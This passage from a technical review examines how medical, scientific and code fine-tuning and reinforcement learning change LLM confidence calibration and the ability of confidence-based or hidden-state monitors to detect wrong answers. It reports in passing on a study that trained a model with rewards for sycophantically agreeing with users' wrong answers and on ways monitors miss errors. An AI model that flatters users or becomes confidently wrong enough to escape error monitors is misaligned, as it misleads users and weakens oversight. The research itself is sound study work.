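The medical model chose the right definition for 74.1% of terms, against 76.1% for the general model, and judged 53.1% of terms correctly in the jargon task, against 58.8%. The gap on definitions could be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the prompt's description of the model as a clinical assistant. The jargon gap remained across five versions of the prompt.

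On both tasks, the general model's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely than UltraMedical's did. UltraMedical was overconfident, and its accuracy fell below its confidence in the high-confidence range. Keng and Sun plot this but report neither ECE nor AUROC.

On the jargon task, UltraMedical and the general model disagreed on 565 terms, and in 563 of those cases UltraMedical answered "jargon" and the general model did not. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of the 565, and all but one of these were ordinary words, such as "elevated", that it called jargon. The general model was wrong on the other 197, and all but one of these were jargon that it missed, such as "dressings" for wound coverings. Fine-tuning seems to have acted much like adding a constant to the score for "jargon".

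Such a shift harms a confidence monitor in a way that sharpening does not. Tripling every log-odds leaves the order of two-option answers unchanged, but adding a constant can reorder them. Suppose a model judges four terms, and fine-tuning adds 2 to its log-odds for "jargon":

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First ordinary word | −1.0: right, confidence 0.73 | 1.0: wrong, confidence 0.73 |
| Second ordinary word | 0.5: wrong, confidence 0.62 | 2.5: wrong, confidence 0.92 |
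| First jargon term | 1.5: right, confidence 0.82 | 3.5: right, confidence 0.97 |
| Second jargon term | −0.5: wrong, confidence 0.62 | 1.5: right, confidence 0.82 |

Accuracy stays at 50%, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. Changing the temperature cannot reverse this drop, but subtracting 2 from the log-odds reverses it completely.

Keng and Sun tried a more elaborate repair, splitting the model's output into contributions from 1,056 components and learning a new weight for each from 1,200 graded examples. The new weights switched off an attention head that biased the model toward the answer "jargon" and raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the task to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by a percentage point, presumably because it had no such bias to correct. Subtracting a constant might have worked as well, but they did not test that.

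UltraMedical's errors were also harder to catch with a fixed threshold. Where only one model was wrong, the average gap between its two answer scores was 3.04 for UltraMedical and 1.64 for the general model. Those gaps correspond to confidences of about 0.95 and 0.84, so a rule that flags everything below 0.90 would catch a typical error from the general model but miss a typical UltraMedical error.

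Some of the labels may be wrong, though. Medical experts had marked every term in the source dataset as hard for someone with a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then used a program to reclassify a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled an everyday dictionary sense. UltraMedical may therefore have been right about some of the words it "wrongly" called jargon. Both models also got about 1,030 of the same terms wrong, more than a third of the test, as one would expect if many labels were doubtful.

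The comparison also does not show that medical content caused the overconfidence, because any further round of fine-tuning might have had a similar effect. Testing this would require fine-tuning one copy of the general model on medical text and another copy, in the same way, on an equal amount of other text. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled medical version of their own, but the results were too unreliable to use.

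### Questions about medical images

Comparisons between models from different developers are much harder to interpret. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, gave four models 1,179 closed questions about medical images and asked each model to state its confidence. Averaged over three datasets, the results were:

| | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-med | Medical | 44.3% | 0.495 |
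| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7% | 0.564 |
| Molmo | General | 27.7% | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.6% | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-1.5-med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on specialist data may impair calibration. But the two models differ in almost everything else, including original training data, instruction tuning and probably accuracy on these questions. The 17-point gap reflects all these differences combined. Comparing MedVLM-R1 with LLaVA-NeXT would support the opposite conclusion, because the medical model in that pair has the lower ECE.

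*HalluCXR* (2026) also compares poorly matched models, this time on chest X-rays. The biomedical model BiomedCLIP had an expected calibration error of 0.181, better than GPT-5.1 at 0.411 but worse than Gemini 3 Flash at 0.113. BiomedCLIP scores how well a caption matches an image and does not write answers, so it is even less comparable to the general models.

General models with no specialist training are overconfident about medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Average confidence, measured by agreement between sampled answers, exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points, and larger models were not reliably better.

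For detecting mistakes, Du and colleagues' AUROCs matter more than their ECEs. With this many questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so three of the four models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Molmo's lower ECE would do little to help a doctor decide which of its answers to check.

Recalibration would not make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from confidence to the chance of being right on a set of graded questions. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the ECE of stated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042 but did not change AUROC. For a model like LLaVA-1.5-med, whose confidence carries almost no information, it would produce a low ECE but leave AUROC near 0.5.

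Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a second signal. They distorted the image and measured how the model's output changed, to test whether the answer depended on the image. Adding this signal raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average across the eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions.

### Clinical questions by specialty

Agreement between samples works much better than stated confidence on written clinical questions. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. They drew ten responses per question, shuffled the options each time, and calculated semantic entropy over the options that the model chose. At a sampling temperature of 1, the biomedical models and their nearest general counterparts scored as follows:

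| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 58.3% | 0.048 | 0.806 |
| Biomedical, 8B (Bio-Medical-Llama-3) | 66.6% | 0.030 | 0.781 |
| General, 70B (Llama 3.1) | 78.4% | 0.040 | 0.873 |
| Biomedical, 70B (OpenBioLLM) | 69.9% | 0.093 | 0.856 |

The biomedical model was more accurate and better calibrated than the general model at 8 billion parameters, but worse on both counts at 70 billion. Its AUROC was about 0.02 lower at both sizes, but each difference has a standard error of up to about 0.015, so both could be due to chance. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, because the biomedical models build on Llama 3 and the general ones are Llama 3.1.

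Results from all ten models show that ECE can badly mislead someone choosing a model to monitor. The 8-billion-parameter biomedical model had the lowest ECE but the third-lowest AUROC. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, had both the highest AUROC, at 0.898, and the highest ECE, at 0.119. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered only 42% of the questions correctly, but its samples usually disagreed when it was wrong, and its AUROC of 0.868 was among the highest.

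Averages also hide differences between kinds of question. OpenBioLLM was the most accurate model on questions about medical and surgical procedures, at 71.5%, but its semantic entropy had the worst calibration and discrimination on those questions. A hospital that chose it for that accuracy would also get the least reliable warnings of wrong answers.

All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on speech and language pathology, where guessing would get 25%, though the larger ones exceeded 70% in almost every other specialty. The questions may be unusually hard, or some of the reference answers may be wrong. The questions in this specialty account for nearly a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's errors, so wrong reference answers would noticeably affect its calibration and AUROC.

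Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which uses a model's samples to choose a set of answer options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. On the six common specialties, OpenBioLLM's sets averaged 1.40 options and contained the right answer 90.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's sets averaged 1.08 options and contained the right answer only 85.5% of the time. By this test the general model was overconfident and OpenBioLLM was not, although the general model's ECE was less than half of OpenBioLLM's.

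The results for the general 8-billion-parameter model are consistent with a separate experiment. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), agreement between ten sampled responses predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer medical exam questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.804. A linear probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.610 on a separate test set, though it beat five uncertainty measures that need just one response. Liu did not test the probe on a medical specialist model.

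Google's MedGemma and Gemma 3 would make a better-matched pair because they share an architecture and both have 27 billion parameters. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, had both models find the sentences in clinical trial reports that satisfied each item on a reporting checklist. Their stated confidence was far higher than their scores justified. But the scoring required a very close match to the sentences experts had chosen, and both models scored low, so much of the apparent overconfidence may come from the strict marking. The study lists 1,986 results, but testing two models with three prompts on 572 cases should have produced 3,432.

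### Scientific writing

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models fine-tuned on scientific papers with the general models they came from. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then supplied references. One program split the paragraphs into claims and checked them against a published survey of the subject, and a second program looked up the references in a database of publications.

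The table gives the score for supported claims, the score for references that exist (both out of 1) and the typical probability of a token, calculated from the average log-probability:

| | Supported claims | Real references | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B → SciTulu | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 0.89 → 0.84 |
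| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| Tülu 2 70B → SciTulu | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 0.81 → 0.84 |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that scientific models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. Token probability fell in the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in the three larger ones. Assertiveness rose in five of the seven model pairs, but by no more than about 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 6.

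The study measured error rates and average confidence but did not test whether confidence was lower on the responses that contained errors. A model can lose confidence equally on right and wrong answers, which would make its errors no easier to find. The closest the study came to testing detection was a set of correlations across 15,000 responses from six models. Most were close to zero, and assertive wording was unrelated to any other measure. But they pool general and scientific models, so they can't show whether fine-tuning made a difference.

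The grading of claims is also too unreliable for such a test. In a trial, the program's verdicts on claims had an agreement score of 0.05 with those of human annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With grades that noisy, even a good confidence signal would appear unrelated to errors. The check on references is far more reliable, as it matched a manual check for 90% of 115 references. The score for real references fell in all seven pairs, so scientific fine-tuning seems to go with more invented references, but a reader can detect those by looking them up, whatever the model's confidence.

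### Code

Programs suit this kind of research because a test suite can grade them automatically. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. In the simplest version, they subtracted the average hidden state for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. They then scored new programs by how far their hidden states lay along that direction, and counted how often the correct program scored highest among four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

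One study tested three code-specialised models and the general Mistral 7B. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external software libraries, the best method succeeded 73.5% of the time with Mistral, within the range of 71.2% to 77.4% for the code models.

The direction often failed on tasks unlike those used to fit it. When Ribeiro and colleagues fitted it on MBPP+, a different set of programming problems, the method's success on BigCodeBench dropped to 36% for Mistral and 41% for the code models CodeLlama and OpenCoder. With problems that a language model had invented, success dropped to 16–28%, about the level of guessing.

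On the simpler HumanEval problems, the direction worked much better when read from the last token. Fitting the direction on MBPP+ raised the success rate from 74.5% to 79.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 65.4% to 71.0% for OpenCoder, but lowered it from 64.6% to 55.1% for Mistral. On BigCodeBench, reading it from the average over the whole program had worked best, so a developer could not rely on one method for new kinds of task.

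Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the direction reflected differences in style, because the correct and incorrect programs had different authors. They made new pairs by inserting a single bug into a correct program. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs accurately distinguished the correct programs from the buggy ones, but it did not work for choosing among the original candidates.

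The study compares models from different families, so it doesn't show how specialising in code affects error detection. That would require comparing a code model with the general model it was built from, such as Qwen2.5-Coder with Qwen2.5.

### Law

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) tests SaulLM, a model pretrained on legal documents, and finds that this training substantially improved precision, to 81%. It reports how often the answers were right, but not whether the model's confidence could be used to identify the wrong ones.

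*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) measures how well calibrated general models such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 are on legal questions. All were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Some of the measured overconfidence may come from grading, since the SaulLM study found far fewer errors once its graders allowed for wordy answers. Neither study compares the calibration of a legal model with that of the general model it was built from.

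A model may not need medical or legal training to give more reliable confidence estimates in those fields. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on general knowledge, trivia and maths questions also improved its calibration and discrimination on questions from other fields, including medicine and law.

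## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and other scored tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess receives as much as a right answer the model was sure of. The experiments below compare models just before and just after reinforcement learning, and several change the reward to also favor accurate confidence.

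### Why the reward favours certainty

Take again the look-alike questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, so that a model giving A with probability q earns 0.4 + 0.2q on average. If z is the log-odds of q, this reward rises with z at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,(0.4+0.2\,q)=0.2\,q\,(1-q)$$

This is positive for every q below 1, so the pull towards certainty weakens but never reverses. At q = 0.6, ten samples almost never all agree. Near q = 1, they nearly always agree, but 40% of the unanimous answers are wrong.

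Now suppose the test also includes an equal number of questions on which the best guess is right 95% of the time. Confidences of 0.60 on the original questions and 0.95 on the new ones give an AUROC of 0.75. Training pushes both confidences towards 1. AUROC would be 0.5 if both reached 1, but until then they stay in the same order. With plain gradient ascent, confidence on the new questions is about 0.998 by the time confidence on the original ones reaches 0.99. A new threshold between these values would still separate the two groups, but an old one at 0.80 would flag nothing. The gap in log-odds also shrinks from 2.5 to 1.6, so random variation between questions hides it more easily.

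A model can earn the highest possible reward without putting all its probability on a single response, contrary to the proof that Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Two correct solutions to the same problem earn the same reward, so a model that writes each of them half the time also scores perfectly. The reward pushes the model towards one final answer, but it does not depend on how the model words the solution.

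### Entropy collapse

Wording often loses its variety anyway, because of how the training works. Nearly all of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each problem and gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

Here r_i is the response's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Tokens that are already likely appear in more samples, so GRPO raises their probability more often, which lowers the probability of alternatives that the model did not sample.

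Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured the result by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems:

| | Token entropy | Accuracy on maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
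| Learning only from right answers | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Learning only from wrong answers | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| GRPO with a bonus when entropy is low | 0.309 | 45.4% |

An entropy of 0.366 corresponds to a probability split of 88% to 12% between two tokens, and 0.018 to a split of about 99.75% to 0.25%. Making four updates per batch instead of one lowered entropy further but added less than one point of accuracy. The last row shows that a model can learn as much while keeping most of its entropy.

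Training settings strongly affect how much entropy a model has after reinforcement learning. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, and when Jin and colleagues relaxed that limit from 20% to 28%, entropy ended at 0.539, above where it started. Such differences in settings may partly explain why reinforcement learning left Olmo 3 with 93% of its variety in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments.

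It is less clear whether entropy collapse harms the ranking of answers. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average log-probability of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them, which they read as weaker discrimination. But shrinking every log-probability toward zero by the same factor would also narrow the gap, without changing AUROC. They report no AUROC, so their result doesn't show whether the ranking got worse.

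### Confidence after GRPO

Ma and colleagues, who reported AUROC, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps and sampled eight answers to each problem in AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. A confidence threshold of 0.90 was slightly above the mean before training but about two and a half standard deviations below it afterwards. A detector that flags answers below that threshold would therefore flag very few of the trained model's answers, although 57.5% of them were still wrong.

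The ranking suffered less, at least for confidence based on token probabilities. These are averages over five sets of maths problems:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

For token probability, the paper's summary row lists an AUROC of 0.796 before training and an ECE of 0.248 after it, but neither matches the average of the paper's five results. The corrected average AUROC fell by 0.027, about half the drop calculated from the summary row. AUROC rose on three sets of programming tasks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. Stated confidence did worse on maths, where it ended close to guessing.

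ECE fell because accuracy rose faster than confidence, but the exact ECE values are doubtful. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is at least 0.55 for the trained model on AIME24, yet the paper reports an ECE of 0.370. The two results must come from different versions of the confidence score.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract a penalty for miscalibration from the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

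$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

$$E[R]=p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by reporting q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the model also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right. On the 60–40 questions, answering A with confidence 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, answering A with full confidence earns 0.20, and answering B with confidence 0.4 earns 0.16.

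Some penalties for miscalibration can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared gap, a calibrated answer on these questions earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model in two separate runs. One used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed, and the other used maths problems. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

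| | HotpotQA | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR, stated confidence | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.26, 0.47 |
| Ordinary RLVR, answer probability | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.26, 0.52 |
| Ordinary RLVR, linear probe | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.13, 0.65 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.10, 0.67 |

RLCR's accuracy was within a point of ordinary RLVR's on both tasks. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model got 37% of answers wrong, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which suggests that it claimed near-total confidence every time. But the probability it assigned to its answers separated right from wrong slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so a developer who checked only the ordinary model's stated confidence would have missed a usable signal. On maths, answer probability was almost useless, probably because the model had settled on its answer while writing out the reasoning.

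RLCR corrects the stated confidence but leaves samples agreeing too often, because the reward is still highest when the model always gives its best guess. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, drew three answers per question from models trained on medical diagnosis. Their diversity score, which is 1 when all three answers differ, was 0.62 after ordinary RLVR and 0.50 after RLCR. Their alternative trains the model to list several answers with a confidence for each, and rewards it for every right answer on the list. On the 60–40 questions, the model can then list both A and B, so it no longer gains by suppressing B. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

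The training algorithm can also spoil a well-designed reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes models that learned to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. With the same logarithmic reward, GRPO made them highly overconfident, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. The culprit is the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the outcome is "yes" 60% of the time and the model's reports cluster around q. Without the division, the average push on q is

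$$\frac{0.6}{q}-\frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

which is zero at q = 0.6. The division removes the denominators, because it rescales each group's rewards to the same spread. The push becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 whatever q is, and the reports drift towards certainty.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues object that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward makes the two goals conflict. A model tends to be more confident when it is right, so training for accuracy raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. In their tests, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy on maths, compared with 60.4% for plain GRPO.

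Their repair is called decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO). It applies the reward for a right answer only to the tokens of the solution, and a second reward only to the tokens that state the confidence c:

$$R_c=-\,|c-t|,\qquad t=\lambda\,m+(1-\lambda)\,a$$

The target t combines the response's own grade, a, with the share of correct answers in its group, m. Across the five maths sets, accuracy averaged 60.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.128. On AIME24, AUROC reached 0.914.

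The absolute gap is an odd choice because it rewards the median target rather than the mean. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a question are right, the model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, and λ is one half. The target is then 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average absolute gap is smallest at c = 0.8, which is too confident, while the average squared gap is smallest at c = 0.6.

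Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, use the squared gap and also stop sampling the confidence as text. Models that write out a number tend to repeat a few favourites. On maths, RLCR's reports allowed only 15 different thresholds and DCPO's only 22. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and takes the model's confidence from the difference between their logits:

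$$c=\sigma(z_H-z_L)$$

This value varies continuously, and training can adjust it directly without waiting for the model to sample a better number. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose confidence was far from their grade. With Qwen3-8B on maths, one CREDO run reached 75.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. Over three runs, RLCR averaged 68.2%, 0.159 and 0.831, and DCPO averaged 72.2%, 0.217 and 0.848.

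Fan and colleagues recovered part of the gain without further training by averaging over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by probability, instead of sampling one number. For the model trained with plain GRPO, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864, while ECE stayed at about 0.19. The model's output distribution therefore contained a much better ranking of its answers than the sampled numbers did.

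Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add a second report, the model's confidence in its reasoning. Write c_a for confidence in the answer and c_r for confidence in the reasoning. RL-ARC subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\lambda_{pos}\,(c_a-c_r)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad \lambda_{neg}\,c_r^2\ \text{ if wrong}$$

The extra term pulls the best report slightly below the true chance of being right. With both weights at 0.5 and p = 0.6, the expected reward is highest at a c_a of about 0.54. That bias could help on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually too confident. For Qwen3-8B on tasks unlike its training data, RL-ARC gave an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.22 and 0.66 for RLCR. AUROC gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which reached only 0.60 on maths, while a separate model trained to predict errors reached 0.72.

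*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit shared by all methods that sample a confidence as text. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence reports that the model makes, in proportion to how often it makes them. In three models the researchers checked, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, so training rarely had a low number to reward. Supervised training on varied confidence reports before RLCR reduced ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863.

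### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

These studies also allow a comparison of stated confidence before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, with no reward for calibration. All but the first row involve training on maths:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, trained task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
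| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 56% → 73% | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B | 41% → 57% | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B | 33% → 59% | 0.61 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3 8B | 56% → 67% | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 46% → 57% | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.44 → 0.37 | not tested |
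| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 44% → 71% | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 59% → 64% | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

On the trained task, ECE fell in all eight comparisons. The drop was never much larger than the gain in accuracy, so better answers can explain nearly all of it. On other tasks, ECE rose in six of seven comparisons. The exception was the study by Fan and colleagues, where training on maths also raised accuracy on the other task, code. A developer who checked ECE only on problems like those used in training would see calibration improve in every case.

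The ranking worsened in five comparisons and improved in three. The results for Qwen3-8B conflict even between studies that trained it on the same maths dataset, so the starting model doesn't determine the outcome. Differences in prompts and training settings seem the most likely cause. Fan and colleagues' three GRPO runs also varied widely, with a reported AUROC of 0.775 ± 0.062.

### Rewarding agreement instead of truth

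A reward can also favour wrong answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 3,000 trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to agree. Agreement earned 1, contradiction −1 and anything else 0.2, with up to 0.5 more for words such as "certainly". For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned a second copy on the right answers and left a third unchanged. The test was 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU:

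| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| SFT on right answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| GRPO for agreement | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Despite the title, calibration did not collapse. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.006 over the unchanged model, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time. The 95% interval for each ECE is about 0.05 wide. Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions could confirm an effect of this size, but based on the intervals, it might take about 70,000 if the models' errors were independent. The number is probably lower because the models answered the same questions.

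The training may also have been too weak to make the model sycophantic. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts that Sahoo examined, so GRPO had few agreeable responses to reward.

Recalibration worked about as well for the sycophantic model as for the others. Sahoo used 200 graded questions to fit matrix scaling, which reweights the log-probabilities of the four options with 20 parameters, and tested it on the remaining 800. The sycophantic model's final ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the SFT model. Sahoo stresses this difference, but it is tiny, and both values are below the unchanged model's 0.060. The experiment shows that recalibration restored the confidence levels, but Sahoo reports no AUROC, so we can't tell whether wrong answers were still easy to pick out.

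The MMLU questions also contained no suggestion from a user, so the experiment tests whether rewarding agreement affects the model on ordinary questions. It doesn't measure the model's confidence when it goes along with a user's mistake, which is where an error monitor would matter most.

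## The truth direction in hidden states before and after post-training

Post-training shifts a model's confidence and often makes its sampled answers agree more, so a monitor that relies on either needs checking after every round of training. A monitor that reads hidden states might avoid this problem if the hidden states for true and false statements differ in the same way before and after post-training. Several studies have looked for such a difference by giving models short statements and comparing the hidden states.

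### Computing the direction

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a very simple method. They ran true and false statements through a model, took the hidden state h(s) at the last token of each statement s in one middle layer, and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$t=\frac{1}{|D_{true}|}\sum_{s\in D_{true}}h(s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{false}|}\sum_{s\in D_{false}}h(s)$$

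The vector t is the truth direction. To score a new statement, they projected its hidden state onto t, which amounts to using t as the weights of a linear probe:

$$p=\sigma\bigl(h(s)\cdot t\bigr)$$

The weights are calculated from two averages, without a fitting procedure. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with an average of (1, −0.5) for true statements and (−1, 0.5) for false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives t = (2, −1). A new statement at (0.5, −0.5) has a projection of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true. The cut-off at zero works here because the projections of the two averages lie on opposite sides of it. Researchers can arrange this by first subtracting the overall mean from every hidden state.

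### Llama and Mistral before and after

Du and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two models tuned separately from it, Meta's instruct version and the SFT version of Tülu 3. The truth directions of all three had a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

They then tested whether a probe computed on the base model could classify a tuned model's hidden states. The statements covered six topics (cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical elements and scientific facts), and each probe was computed on five topics and tested on the sixth. The accuracies on the tuned models were:

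| | Cities, own probe | Cities, base model's probe | Six-topic average, own probe | Six-topic average, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 84.5% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 94.7% | 95.9% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 95.9% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

The base model's probe did better than the tuned model's own probe in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Neither probe was trained on the test topic, so the tuned model's own probe had no guaranteed advantage.

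Du and colleagues could also flip a tuned model's answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or back by adding the truth direction to its hidden states or subtracting it. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in the answer probabilities. On this measure, the effects of the base model's direction and the tuned model's own direction never differed by more than 0.04.

One missing case weakens the conclusion that post-training preserves the direction. Du and colleagues also tried an SFT version of Mistral 7B, but left it out because its results in the probe experiment were no better than guessing. The same model had judged statements about cities well in an earlier experiment. If its probes failed even though the model could tell true statements from false ones, that would be evidence against the conclusion.

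Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found a similar inheritance in individual attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. They fitted a separate probe to each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from hallucinated ones, given some context, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. The scores of a base model correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 with those of versions trained to handle images. When the two models received different datasets, the correlations for the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64.

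These results show that the same heads carry the signal after further training, but they don't show that a probe fitted before that training still works, because Choi and colleagues fitted new probes to each model. Choi and colleagues also stress the near-zero correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head in one model to match the fifth head in an unrelated model.

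### What moved, and what did not explain confidence

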